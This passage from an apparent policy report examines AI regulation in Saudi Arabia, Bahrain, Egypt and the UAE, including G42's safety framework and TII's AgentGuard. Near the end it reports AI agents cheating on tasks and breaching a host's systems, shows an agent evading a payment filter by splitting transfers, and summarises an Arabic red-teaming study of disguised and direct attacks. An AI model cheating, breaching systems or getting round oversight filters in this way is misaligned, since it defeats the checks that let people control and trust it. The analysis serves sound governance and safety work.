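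Staff then monitor the bot for as long as it runs. They check its error rates and its fairness across groups against preset warning levels, investigate incidents, and update the risk register when something changes. Nurses could review a random sample of conversations each month, sorted by dialect.

The scoring also misses risks that build up across organisations. If 200 small clinics each used the same bot for 1,000 conversations a year, each clinic would have roughly a 5 per cent chance of a missed emergency. Each would rate the event as unlikely and give it a score of 6, in the medium band. Together, the clinics would still miss ten emergencies a year, as many as the hospital did before it added the rule. No single register would show this, so SDAIA would need to collect the scores and the number of users to find it.

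In SDAIA's own worked example, which is an easier case, a government agency uses a language model to draft memos and reports. A person reviews everything the model writes, and the model receives no sensitive information. SDAIA identifies eight risks and rates them all as medium. The agency can show that it considered each risk, but the ratings do not help it decide which to address first.

### Loss of control

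Besides product faults and privacy, the framework covers "loss of human control", which it lists under human-machine interaction. Its safety category includes unintended behavior by AI systems and risks from several systems working together. The newspaper Okaz gave a different list of seven risk types when it reported the launch. That list largely repeated the ethical principles and omitted both loss of control and deliberate misuse, so a reader could conclude that SDAIA had ignored them.

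SDAIA lists loss of human control beside over-reliance and excessive trust. This suggests it is mainly concerned with people handing too many decisions to a machine, as the Okaz columnist Hassan Al-Shamrani feared, and less with a system that resists correction. Its officials do know about this second, more extreme danger. According to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia contributes to preparing first international report on AI safety* (2025), SDAIA contributed to the first International AI Safety Report, which discusses loss of control at length.

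The scoring method handles such a danger badly. A catastrophe with a 0.9 per cent chance per year counts as rare, so it scores 1 × 4 = 4, or medium. A drafting tool that is nearly certain to misspell a few names gets the same score. Over ten years, a 0.9 per cent yearly chance becomes about 8.6 per cent, and few people would accept that risk of an irreversible disaster.

SDAIA's definition of risk includes uncertainty, but the multiplication used to calculate the risk score leaves it out. If one expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.5 per cent and another at 20 per cent, the score could be 4 or 12. Assessors could record the whole range, and SDAIA could require senior officials to review every catastrophic risk, however unlikely it seems. A hospital would still have little basis for estimating whether a foreign developer might lose control of its model. The developer is better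 placed to estimate this, but the framework sets no capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has promised to apply stronger safeguards.

### Penalties under the data law

The hospital faces penalties under the Personal Data Protection Law, which came into force in September 2023 and gave companies a year to comply. The law covers the processing of personal data in Saudi Arabia, as well as organisations abroad that process the data of people living there. It therefore applies to a foreign supplier that stores patients' messages on its own servers, though collecting a fine from a company with no Saudi office could be difficult.

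Meenagh and colleagues set out the main penalties. Anyone who unlawfully discloses sensitive data to harm the person concerned or for personal gain can face two years in prison, a fine of up to 3 million riyals (about $800,000), or both. Other violations can bring a warning or a fine of up to 5 million riyals (about $1.3 million), which may double for a repeat offence. A court can confiscate money gained from a violation, and victims can claim compensation for material or moral damage.

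If a hospital employee sold patients' conversations to an insurer, the employee could go to prison. If the hospital carelessly left the same conversations on an open server, a fine would be more likely because nobody intended harm. In both cases, a patient whose employer learned of their illness could seek compensation.

If a hospital's chatbot handled a patient's data lawfully but told her to stay home during a heart attack, the data law would give her family little help. They would need to rely on medical regulation or general liability law, under which they might have to prove that someone was at fault. The framework could help them do this, because a risk register would show what the hospital knew about missed emergencies and when.

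The maximum fine of 5 million riyals is also small for a large technology company. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion earns that much in a little over an hour. Damage to its reputation or the loss of government contracts may be a stronger deterrent. AI in Arabia (2026), a website whose figures need confirmation, reports 48 decisions against violators across 2024 and 2025. If that is right, SDAIA is enforcing the law, but the count does not show how severe the penalties were.

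### One authority with three jobs

SDAIA administers the data law and writes the country's main AI guidance, and it also exists to spread AI. Meenagh and colleagues quote its mission to make the kingdom a leader among "data driven economies" and note that 66 of the 96 strategic objectives in Vision 2030, the national development plan, concern data and AI. SDAIA runs the Year of Artificial Intelligence campaign and, according to Leaders MENA, has urged all participants to use the same communication guidelines. Its National Center for Artificial Intelligence develops AI systems and advises the government. SDAIA also made ALLaM, an Arabic language model that the state company Humain has since taken up.

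This arrangement may have practical advantages. Spreading the kingdom's scarce AI specialists across several agencies could leave each agency without enough expertise to question a supplier. People who have built a language model are more likely to know where one fails. A single authority can also give hospitals and ministries a common vocabulary and teach it quickly. Alriyadh Daily's *SDAIA Showcases National AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes a forum where SDAIA introduced the framework to more than 150 specialists from 45 public and private bodies.

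SDAIA shares AI governance with other regulators, however. In NCA (2026), the National Cybersecurity Authority invited comments until August on separate AI guidelines that cover agents. In July the communications regulator issued its own, expressly non-binding AI guide for technology companies. The hospital's supplier might have to consult all three authorities, and a health regulator as well. Saudi Arabia therefore gets only part of the coherence expected from a single authority, but still risks a conflict of interest.

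That conflict can arise even when no one is corrupt. An official who has spent a year persuading hospitals to adopt AI will find it awkward to announce that one of the hospitals' chatbots is unsafe. The announcement would also count against the adoption targets the government uses to judge the official's agency. SDAIA would have to investigate itself if the unsafe system were its own.

The United States had a similar problem with nuclear power. Its Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed reactors, and critics argued that it played down safety concerns to help the industry grow. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave oversight to a separate regulator that had no duty to promote nuclear power. People continued to complain that the regulator was too close to the industry.

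Saudi Arabia could separate the roles in the same way, but this would divide its scarce experts. As a smaller step, SDAIA could publish its decisions under the data law, with the names and reasons, so that lawyers and journalists could see whether it treats state companies as strictly as private ones. It could also have its own systems audited by people it does not employ and cannot dismiss. Patients can already claim compensation whether or not SDAIA chooses to act, but only after the harm has happened.

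## Draft AI laws in Bahrain and Egypt, and the limits of voluntary rules

Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia has a general AI law. Bahrain has been trying to write one since April 2024, when its Shura Council, the 40-member upper house appointed by the king, approved a 38-article proposal. Ali Al Shehabi, vice-chairman of the council's human rights committee, put it forward with four colleagues. According to The Daily Tribune's *Bahrain Takes Steps Towards AI Regulation with New Proposed Law*, he wanted swift action because many countries had no suitable legal framework.

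According to The Daily Tribune's *Bahrain Shura Council approves law to curb AI abuse*, only one member, Bassam Albinmohamed, voted against the law. He agreed with its aim but said that a country of Bahrain's size might lack bargaining power with technology suppliers. He wanted the Gulf states to act together, as the EU does. Bahrain has about 1.6 million residents and the GCC about 60 million, so suppliers would find a common Gulf rule much harder to ignore.

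### What the Bahraini bill would forbid

The Information & eGovernment Authority (iGA), which runs Bahrain's digital services, summarised the bill in *UNESCO’s Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Methodology Report* (2025). A new AI Unit would monitor compliance, and developers and operators would need licences. The bill would ban dangerous machines that nobody controls, complete reliance on AI for life-or-death decisions, and manipulative content such as deepfakes. It would also ban uses that restrict people's freedoms or evaluate them unfairly. Anyone harmed by an AI system could claim compensation from its owner or operator.

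Press reports from 2024 give most of the penalties. The Malayalam-language newspaper Madhyamam has the clearest breakdown, and the table combines it with figures from The Daily Tribune and the iGA.

| Conduct | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Letting AI take a decision that needs human judgement | Fine of up to 1,000 dinars (about $2,650) |
| Programming or introducing AI that violates personal liberty, privacy or social traditions | Fine of up to 2,000 dinars |
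| Developing AI without a licence | Fine of 1,000 to 10,000 dinars |
| Designing software that promotes division, altering official statements, or making malicious fakes | Prison, and a fine of up to 20,000 dinars |
| Using AI for unrest, political disturbance, subversion or incitement to terrorism | At least three years in prison |

Gulf Daily News gave the penalties as at least three years in jail or a fine of up to 2,000 dinars, combining the heaviest punishment with one of the lightest. The Daily Tribune gives the fine for offences involving division and fakes as "BD5,000 to BD2,000". The second figure is presumably a misprint for 20,000, the maximum in the iGA's summary.

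These penalties are much harsher on speech than on careless automation. A hospital that let software decide who gets an intensive care bed might be fined 1,000 dinars, less than the cost of a few days in that bed. Someone who edited a minister's statement as a joke could go to prison, depending on how a court interpreted "altering". The AI Unit could also warn the hospital, impose an administrative fine that rises with the severity of the violation, or withdraw its licence. The hospital would probably worry most about losing its licence. Dalal Al Zayed, one of the bill's five sponsors, stressed licence withdrawal when she described the bill to the newspaper Al Bilad in July 2026.

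### Objections from Bahrain's own government

The government had six months to turn the proposal into a formal bill and send it to the elected Council of Representatives. Darwish reports in *AI Regulation Bill Faces Pushback as Bahrain Eyes Practical Alternatives* that the government also sent the council a letter criticising the bill at length. Officials said that Bahrain's Civil Code and its laws on personal data, cybercrime and electronic transactions already did most of what the bill was meant to do. Article 57 of the data law, for instance, lets people claim compensation when someone mishandles their data.

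Like the Saudi data law, that article would do little for a patient whose clinic handled her scan lawfully but sent her home because its software missed a tumour. The bill would name the system's owner or operator as the person she could claim from.

The officials' drafting objections are harder to answer. The bill does not make clear whether a "processor" is a person, a machine or both. It would apply only to organisations based in Bahrain, whereas the data law also covers organisations abroad that use infrastructure in the country. If the clinic's software came from a developer based in California, the patient could pursue the clinic, but the bill would not cover the developer.

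The government suggested a regulatory sandbox instead, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision before a wider launch. Bahrain's central bank already runs one for financial technology. Officials can learn a lot about companies that apply to join a sandbox, but it won't help them supervise fraudsters who clone voices, because those people will not apply.

The iGA's report of November 2025 describes the same bill as a "pivotal advancement", a year after the government's objections became public. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), a tracker of bills around the world, still listed it as before the Council of Representatives in May 2026. Gulf Daily News' *AI legislation ‘must keep pace with technological changes’* (2026) described the law as under debate on 11 October. According to Gulf Daily News, Al Zayed has also said that Bahrain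 plans to draw on the European framework and a model law for Arab states, so the final text may differ from the 2024 version. Bahrain does not appear to have enacted the bill by December 2026.

Two other Bahraini bills concentrate on punishment. The Daily Tribune's *10-year jail term for ‘misusing’ AI* describes one with sentences of up to ten years for AI crimes, and up to five for developers and users of tools that spread falsehoods. The other, signed by three sponsors of the general bill, would add deepfakes to the Cybercrime Law. Gulf Daily News' *Clamp on AI and digital manipulation wins backing* reports that it covers deliberate fabrication without the consent of the people shown, and that the Shura Council has backed it. The Daily Tribune's *Bahrain Moves to Criminalize AI Misuse in Deepfake and Defamation Cases* gives the penalty as prison, a fine of 3,000 to 10,000 dinars, or both.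 This short amendment would help a woman whose face had been put into a pornographic video more than most of the general bill's 38 articles would. However, its concern with family reputation could also shield powerful people from embarrassment.

### Egypt, Morocco and Jordan

Egypt launched its second national AI strategy, which runs until 2030, in January 2025. Its six pillars are governance, technology, data, infrastructure, the business ecosystem and talent, and its targets include 30,000 AI specialists and more than 250 AI companies. A strategy like this directs ministries and budgets but gives citizens no rights they can enforce in court.

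A separate bill on AI applications has been in Egypt's parliament since June 2024. The Inter-Parliamentary Union reports that the bill would sort AI systems by risk, target deepfakes and biased algorithms, and offer investment support and sandboxes. It combines the risk levels of the EU's law with the sandbox that Bahrain's government prefers. Four parliamentary committees were still considering it jointly in May 2026.

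Another Egyptian bill is much narrower but more useful for the people it covers. Sada El-Balad reports that Bassam Al-Sawaf, a member of parliament, has proposed a law on digital education and AI. A person would have to review important educational decisions, and students could object when an AI system's decision affected their rights. For example, a student accused of cheating because software found that her essay resembled machine-written text could demand that a teacher look at her drafts. The bill requires schools to consider whether the system's output can be explained, but only as far as technically possible, which gives a school with an opaque system an easy excuse. It also leaves the membership of a new national council to later regulations, which may take years. Egypt did not issue the regulations for its 2020 data protection law until November 2025.

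The EU's AI Act has influenced legislation in Morocco, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union, but the country's data protection commission had already paused one use of AI without waiting for a law on AI. The commission, which enforces a 2009 privacy law, declared a moratorium on facial recognition in August 2019 and extended it into 2020.

Jordan's AI strategy for 2023 to 2027 and its 2022 charter of AI ethics carry no penalties, but its 2023 Cybercrime Law does. In June 2024 a court sentenced the journalist Heba Abu Taha under that law to a year in prison for inciting discord, after she wrote about Jordanian companies' trade with Israel. Bahrain's proposed offence of designing software that "promotes division" is similar enough to Jordan's offence of inciting discord to cause concern.

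No Arab state appears to have a general AI law in force. Albous and colleagues found none in the Gulf in January 2025. In May 2026, the Bahraini and Egyptian texts were still bills, and Algeria was preparing one. This could change quickly because Gulf rulers can legislate by decree with little warning. There are binding rules on particular subjects, such as data protection laws and the Dubai financial zone's regulation on autonomous systems.

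### Six Gulf strategies compared

The study by Albous and colleagues provides the most systematic evidence that Gulf governments prefer soft regulation. They collected six national AI strategies published between 2018 and 2024, one from each GCC state, and rejected ten other documents as irrelevant. They read the strategies alongside privacy and cybersecurity laws, official statements, academic work and news reports.

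Two of the researchers coded the texts by theme, using categories they had set in advance. Their agreement was 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement. If two coders would agree on half the cases by chance, a kappa of 0.78 means they agreed on 89 per cent. This is good evidence that the coding was consistent, but it does not show that the documents describe what governments do.

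The researchers then applied two theories. The first, from the American political scientist John Kingdon, holds that policy changes when officials recognise a problem, have a workable solution and find the political will to act. Albous and colleagues found all three in the UAE and, to a slightly lesser degree, in Saudi Arabia. Political will was missing in Oman and Kuwait, where strategies lacked concrete steps and measurable goals. The second theory concerns who takes part in decisions. Companies and universities had some role in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but civil society had little role anywhere in the bloc.

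The study also counts how many of the six strategies mention each ethical principle. All six mention privacy, five mention accountability, five mention transparency and four mention fairness. Only three mention human oversight (the UAE's, Bahrain's and Oman's), and only three mention robustness and safety (the UAE's, Kuwait's and Oman's). The study also gives each principle a score of ln(6/n), where n is the number of strategies that mention it. Privacy scores zero, while "benefit to humanity", found only in Qatar's strategy, scores 1.79. The score measures how unusual a principle is, but a reader could easily mistake it for a measure of importance, and the plain counts are more informative.

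Governments issued a total of four AI strategies and ethical guidelines in 2024 but added only one new legal provision on AI. From this pattern, Albous and colleagues conclude that reliance on voluntary rules helps companies innovate but leaves ethical standards hard to enforce.

The study acknowledges that documents can miss informal practice and that it did not measure long-term effects. It treats a strong data protection law as a sign that a government wants wider participation, and praises the UAE's 2021 law on that basis, although the law exempts government data and still lacks its implementing regulations. It criticises Kuwait's rules, which also exclude the government's own use of data. The study is also inconsistent about Bahrain. It credits every Gulf state with a comprehensive strategy, then attributes Bahrain's weakness to the lack of one. The iGA's report supports the second claim,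 since Bahrain's national AI strategy was still a draft in late 2025.

### Since January 2025

Gulf governments have published many AI rules since the study's cut-off, most of them voluntary. Bahrain launched a national AI policy and adopted a GCC manual on AI ethics on the same day in July 2025, according to the Information & eGovernment Authority (iGA) in *Bahrain Launches National AI Policy and Adopts GCC Ethics Manual* (2025). The policy covers legal compliance, AI adoption, public education and cooperation. The iGA says the policy regulates AI use across the country, but Radhi, Alali and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Governance 2026*, describe it as a set of internal government principles. Their narrower reading is probably safer, because they are Bahraini lawyers who advise companies on their obligations.

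Under the GCC manual, AI should respect human dignity, Islamic values and the region's cultural identity, and preserve human autonomy. In October 2026 the bloc's digital government ministers went further and adopted a joint AI strategy. *GCC Ministerial Committee for Digital Government approves AI Strategy* (2026), a report by the UAE's state news agency, WAM, mentions no binding duties or penalties. The strategy could be a step towards the common front that Albinmohamed wanted, if the ministers later agree on common requirements for suppliers.

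Saudi Arabia's risk framework and the UAE central bank's guidance for lenders are also voluntary, though they are far more detailed than the strategies of 2018 to 2024. Albous and colleagues found no mention of human oversight in some of those strategies, including Saudi Arabia's, but the new Saudi framework explicitly addresses loss of human control. Their central finding has held up well, but their counts of principles are already out of date.

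### Ethicswashing and surveillance

In *The Gulf's AI Rise and the Risk of Entrenching Authoritarianism*, development policy researcher Dima Toukan (2025) accepts that flexible rules can help innovation but warns that non-binding ones are open to ethicswashing. The national strategies give more weight to the economy than to social concerns, and Toukan fears that stronger AI without adequate safeguards would help governments suppress dissent. Other countries in the region may then copy the model.

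Surveillance is the clearest example of the gap between principle and practice. In 2021, all six Gulf states accepted UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which says that governments should not use AI for mass surveillance. The Dubai police's facial recognition and Riyadh's park cameras seem to conflict with this, but no court or inspector enforces the recommendation, so nobody can make either city defend its system. UNESCO's foreword to Bahrain's readiness report says that light-touch regulation is insufficient.

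Toukan refers to a record of surveillance and repression across borders without naming cases, but researchers have documented some. In August 2021, the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto reported that the iPhones of nine Bahraini activists had been hacked between June 2020 and February 2021 with Pegasus, spyware made by an Israeli company. It attributed at least four of the attacks to Bahrain's government with high confidence. The government called the allegations unfounded.

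Pegasus can copy a phone without AI, but AI makes the stolen material far easier to use. If each phone held 50,000 messages and an officer could read 500 an hour, nine phones would take one officer 900 hours, or more than five months of full-time work. A language model could search the same messages in an afternoon, list everyone who planned to attend a protest and map who knew whom. The shortage of officers has always limited how many people a state can watch closely, and AI removes much of that limit.

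Outside checks on such a programme are weak in Bahrain. A court dissolved Al Wefaq, the largest opposition group, in 2016. In 2017 the authorities suspended *Al-Wasat*, widely regarded as the country's only independent newspaper, and it closed. The interior minister, who is responsible for the police, also chairs the committee that directed the national AI policy, and so is in charge of rules that ought to restrain the police.

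Governments may still be sincere about their ethical principles. An iGA official who tests a chatbot for bias because the policy recommends it has done something useful. Ethicswashing would be easier to rule out if governments named projects they had cancelled or changed because of their principles.

### Whether to legislate early

The governments' best argument against an early law comes from Europe. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Bahrain's bill also looks dated. It makes the owner of a "robot or programmed machine" liable for damage, wording that fits a delivery robot much better than an AI agent that a shopkeeper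 rents monthly from a foreign company.

A legislature can avoid most of this by putting the lasting rules in the statute and leaving the details to regulations. A right to compensation, or to have a person review a refusal, does not depend on how a model works. Bahrain's bill takes this approach in part, since it requires each ministry to write rules for its own sector, which officials could update without returning to parliament. Regulations can take a long time to arrive, as the Emirati and Egyptian data laws show, but a fixed deadline in the statute would reduce that risk.

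Waiting also leaves broad existing criminal laws in place. In July 2020 a Cairo court sentenced two young women, Haneen Hossam and Mawada al-Adham, to two years in prison over their TikTok videos, under a 2018 cybercrime law that forbids violating "family values". An appeal court threw out those prison terms in January 2021, but by then prosecutors had brought trafficking charges, which led to new prison terms. Egypt prosecuted the women without an AI law, so rejecting the Bahraini bill would not by itself protect speech.

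### What a binding law could protect

A general AI law would probably protect Bahrainis from private companies better than voluntary principles do. A patient suing a clinic, or a customer suing a bank, does not threaten the state, and the courts have little reason to side with a careless software supplier. The risk of having to pay compensation would also give companies a financial reason to test their systems before anyone gets hurt.

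Claims against the state would be much harder. In 2026 both houses of Bahrain's parliament approved a decree-law that bars courts from reviewing any decision on nationality, including its withdrawal. Zawya reports that Al Zayed defended it by saying that the government makes these decisions as a ruling authority and not as an administrative body. Human rights groups counted about 990 people who lost their Bahraini citizenship between 2012 and 2019. The king restored it to 551 of them in April 2019.

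If the Interior Ministry used an AI system to search for disloyal citizens and the system confused a teacher with a militant of the same name, the teacher could lose his nationality. The AI bill forbids unfair evaluations and provides for compensation, but a judge could not review the decision to revoke his nationality, and the teacher might not learn that software had played a part in it.

The bill could also give officials new grounds for prosecution. A student who used AI to animate a cartoon criticizing sectarian discrimination might be charged with promoting division. Prosecutors would have wide discretion, and the student could expect little help from an independent press.

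Bahrain's legislators could drop the offences concerning tradition, division and political disturbance and still keep the bill's useful provisions on compensation, licences for dangerous uses and human review of life-and-death decisions. The narrower deepfake amendment could deal with malicious forgeries if it exempted obvious satire. Protecting people from the state would require further measures, starting with an AI Unit that had the power to inspect police systems and publish its findings. The iGA's summary gives the unit a role in coordinating government bodies but mentions no such power.

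## Safety commitments by Gulf AI developers

On 21 May 2024 two Abu Dhabi developers, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promises about frontier models that no Arab law requires of them. The UK government, which hosted the AI Seoul Summit with South Korea, named both among the first 16 signatories. It added more names to the official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, in February 2025.

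Signatories agreed to assess severe risks throughout a model's life, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and to explain how they would stay below them. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough. The agreement, reproduced in a forum post titled *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, also required each signatory to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

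The commitments carry no penalty for breaking them, and each developer chooses its own thresholds. A company could comply by setting a threshold so high that no model would ever reach it. The main protection against this is that developers publish their frameworks, so outsiders can compare them.

G42's *Publications* page dates the release of its safety framework to 5 February 2025, five days before the French summit opened. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists TII among six signatories that had failed to publish a framework despite committing to do so.

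### What G42 promises

G42 sets capability thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, quotes both in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), its comparison of 12 developers. A model crosses the biological threshold if it could enable someone with only introductory knowledge of biology to develop a weapon, or help design new weapons that do much more damage. It crosses the cyberattack threshold if it could automate powerful attacks on computer systems "in a way that could cause critical damage".

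The term "critical" is hard to test. Magic, an American company that builds coding models, has some thresholds that are easier to test. A model crosses one of them if it makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find an unknown software flaw or break critical infrastructure. Evaluators could estimate that, at least roughly, by timing experts with and without the model.

G42's thresholds do not cover loss of control. G42 mentions autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as possible future additions. Meta's framework also leaves out loss of control, but METR found that Google DeepMind, xAI and the Korean developer Naver all address it in some form. G42's omission becomes more serious as the UAE hands government work to AI agents.

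Before G42 sells access to a new general model, staff test it on public and in-house benchmarks for the two dangers. If it scores worse than another company's model that evaluators have found to be definitely below a threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below that threshold too. Otherwise, G42 studies the ability in depth. Testers reword their requests, train the model further and give it tools, because a model that refuses to answer a question may still be able to answer it.

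The presumption saves a smaller developer a lot of expensive work, but it depends on the benchmark measuring the relevant ability. A model trained on protein data could do badly on a biology quiz and still be better than any chatbot at designing a toxin. G42 says in the framework that it needs new measures for such biological design tools. The presumption also becomes less useful as the best models improve. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model gave real help with such weapons, so the presumption would not cover a G42 model that scored just below it.

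A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards, which G42 arranges in two sets of four levels.

| Level | Protection against misuse by users | Protection against theft of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing beyond ordinary safeguards | Nothing beyond ordinary security, and G42 may release the model openly |
| 2 | Even a determined user cannot reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks | Criminals, terrorists and state-sponsored groups are highly unlikely to obtain the model |
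| 3 | Safeguards withstand sophisticated attempts to get round them | Security withstands concerted attempts with state support |
| 4 | Safeguards withstand concerted attempts with state support | Security withstands concerted attempts with state support |

Level 2 means that G42 monitors conversations as they happen, filters requests and controls who can reach the model file. Level 3 adds encryption and a rule that several people must approve access, so that a single bribed engineer cannot copy the file.

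G42's security levels overlap. Level 2 already mentions state-sponsored groups, and levels 3 and 4 have almost identical aims. G42 says that once a model reaches a threshold, the company will define a more advanced threshold that requires, for example, level 3. The current thresholds therefore seem to require level 2, and G42 has yet to decide what would require a higher level.

If G42 cannot protect a model against misuse to the level the model needs, it "must" restrict the model's deployment. If it cannot secure the model to the level needed, it must pause further development of the model's capabilities. The rule on pausing development is firm, but the rule on deployment is weaker than the Seoul text, since a developer could restrict a model to 500 corporate customers and still be deploying it.

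Level 2 also effectively rules out publishing a model for anyone to download, because the developer cannot secure copies held by others. METR notes that safeguards against misuse work only while the developer keeps the model secure. Anyone with a copy can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Abu Dhabi's developers, who have built much of their reputation on open models, could eventually have to choose between releasing models openly and meeting Level 2.

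### Who decides, and how good the framework is

A four-person Frontier AI Governance Board oversees G42's framework. According to G42's press release, the members are the company's general counsel, Martin Edelman, its technology risk chief, Alexander Trafton, and two executives who oversee responsible AI, Andrew Jackson and Adele O'Herlihy. All four work for G42, and the company's executive committee approves any change to the framework. If the board wanted to pause a model that G42 had promised to a ministry, its members would have to resist the executives they work for.

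Stelling and colleagues scored 12 safety frameworks against 65 criteria, most of which they drew from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. G42 came third with 24 per cent, behind Anthropic (34) and OpenAI (33) and ahead of Meta (21) and Google DeepMind (20). The median was 18 per cent. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that helped G42 write its framework. They disclose this and publish their reasons for each score, so readers can check the scoring.

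G42 owes its rank mostly to its score for governance, one of four equally weighted parts of the assessment. It scored 38 per cent for governance, compared with 17 for identifying risks, 18 for analysing them and 24 for treating them. It was the only company with a dedicated management risk committee, and it scored 90 per cent both for promising annual external audits and for its channels for staff to report problems. It scored zero for board oversight. Without governance, G42 would average just under 20 per cent and rank fifth.

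The researchers graded what companies had written, not what they did, so a low score does not necessarily mean that G42 is careless. The same limitation applies to high scores, such as the 90 per cent SaferAI gave G42 for defining its security levels, even though those levels overlap.

Evaluation results would be the best evidence of G42's conduct, and the researchers criticise the company for not committing to share them. In October 2025, G42 published the transparency report it had promised, the *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, which has about a page on the framework. G42's publications page listed no revised framework in early 2026, by which time the first annual external review was due.

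### TII, Humain and the university

TII signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise to publish a framework. It might argue that it no longer needs one, since the commitments concern only frontier models and its recent Falcon-H1 models are small by frontier standards, with between 500 million and 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). METR notes that both G42 and Magic put off their most intensive tests until their models approach dangerous abilities or frontier performance. TII could keep its promise by setting out a similar trigger in a few pages.

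The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, a state research university in Abu Dhabi, did not sign the Seoul commitments, and Humain did not exist when the signatories met. As of December 2025, neither appeared on METR's list of developers with published frameworks.

The university has published safety results, though. It develops the Jais models with a G42 subsidiary and the American chip company Cerebras, and the technical report *Jais 2* (2026) includes a safety test in Arabic. The test covers how a model answers harmful requests. It doesn't establish whether the model could help a novice build a weapon, which is the risk G42's thresholds address. Outside researchers have published a similar test of Humain's ALLaM.

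### Al Bannai's case for independent testing

Faisal Al Bannai, the presidential adviser who said that nobody would slow down, is also secretary general of the Advanced Technology Research Council, the Abu Dhabi body that oversees TII. Khaleej Times' *UAE official calls for independent AI safety checks amid rapid advances* (2026) reports his conversation with the CNN presenter Becky Anderson at a conference in Abu Dhabi on 6 October. He argued that governments should concentrate on testing because the race would continue, and that a model's developer should not be the only one to declare it safe. He wanted independent reviews, common benchmarks and standards that change with the technology. He also wanted closer scrutiny of AI used in a hospital than of AI that writes emails.

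He is right about self-certification, because a developer that has spent a year and a lot of money on a model has a strong incentive to interpret ambiguous results in its own favor. But his own institute, TII, has not published the framework it promised, so outside testers would not know which results it considers unacceptable.

His two claims are also in tension. If an independent tester finds that a model can break into hospital networks, the test doesn't reduce the danger unless someone delays the model's release or limits its use. Independent testing therefore works only if developers will slow down in particular cases, as G42 has promised to do when its security is inadequate.

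Anderson also raised the difficulty that the government can be investor, regulator, customer and builder at once. Al Bannai acknowledged the tension but said that nobody would wait for a perfect formula. Even without one, the UAE could separate some of those roles.

Al Bannai also considers testing essential to sovereign AI. He said a country must understand the technology well enough to test and develop it, as well as own the intellectual property. He gave the example of a robot running someone else's model. The robot might do its job well, but engineers who could not examine the model would not know its limits or the rare situations in which it becomes dangerous. He called a country in that position "a hostage" to the model's supplier.

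By this standard, a foreign model that engineers can download may be more useful to a country than a domestic one that nobody there fully understands. According to Al Bannai, the UAE adopts the best closed models from abroad and builds open ones at home. The closed models fail his test of sovereignty, so a ministry could reasonably use them to draft letters but not to control traffic lights. Even the home-built models are not yet fully independent, because G42 needs American permission for its most advanced chips.

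### AgentGuard

TII is also developing AgentGuard to stop AI agents from doing things they should not. Al Bannai described it as an extra layer of "circuit breakers" and filters. Such layers generally sit between an agent and the tools it uses. When the agent tries to send a payment or delete a file, the filter checks the action against a set of rules and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. This works even if the agent is untrustworthy, as long as it cannot bypass the filter.

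Khaleej Times' *As AI agent use grows in the UAE* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents cheated on their tasks and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The chief executive of HelpAG, a cybersecurity firm affiliated with the Emirati telecoms company Etisalat, said that his firm gives each of its agents a single task, has other agents supervise them, and holds a human ultimately accountable.

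Al Bannai conceded that AgentGuard would not cover every case, but said it was better than nothing. Some failures are hard for any filter to catch because each step looks harmless. For example, an agent allowed to make payments of up to 10,000 dirhams without approval could empty an account through 200 payments below that limit.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose a ministry's agents take a million actions a day and 100 of them are harmful. A filter that catches 99 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly stops 1 per cent of harmless ones would miss one harmful action a day and raise about 10,000 false alarms, roughly 100 for every real one. Officials reviewing them all would soon start approving them without looking. TII could reduce the number by asking for human review only where a mistake would be serious or irreversible.

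### Whether safety training carries over into Arabic

Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by training it on examples, and for most large models, most of those examples are in English. A model that has learned the general idea that it should not help anyone make a bomb will also refuse in Arabic, but one that has partly learned to react to English wording may not.

*Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (Abed, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ALLaM and the Qatari model Fanar, on 801 human-written Arabic prompts. The prompts cover eight kinds of harm and eight methods of attack, such as disguising the request. Human raters graded the answers on a four-point safety scale. Most of the models failed to defend against half of the unsafe prompts, and there were large safety gaps on weapons and illegal drugs. Direct requests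 were among the most effective attacks, which is worrying because they take no skill.

The researchers conclude that safety training does not readily transfer between languages. They measured how models respond to people who are trying to misuse them, so the result does not mean that half of all Arabic conversations are unsafe. With about 100 prompts for each kind of harm, chance alone could move a category's score by ten percentage points in either direction. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are also several generations old, and newer models may do better.

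*Jais 2* gives a reason to doubt how large the safety gap between Arabic and English is. Its developers used an existing set of about 5,800 Arabic prompts. Around 2,700 were translated from a Chinese dataset via English, with local changes such as replacing the name Haoran with Omar, and 22 native speakers wrote the other 3,100 or so about risks specific to the Arab world. The set's creators had reported that models were significantly more vulnerable in Arabic than in English. The Jais team repeated the method, with GPT-4o as the judge, and had people check a random sample of answers. They found that GPT-4o had often marked safe answers as unsafe.

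An error like this can make a model look less safe in one language than in another when it is equally safe in both. Suppose a model gives 50 unsafe answers out of 1,000 in each language, and the judge flags all of them. If the judge also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the safe answers in English and 5 per cent in Arabic, the model will appear unsafe about 6 per cent of the time in English and nearly 10 per cent in Arabic.

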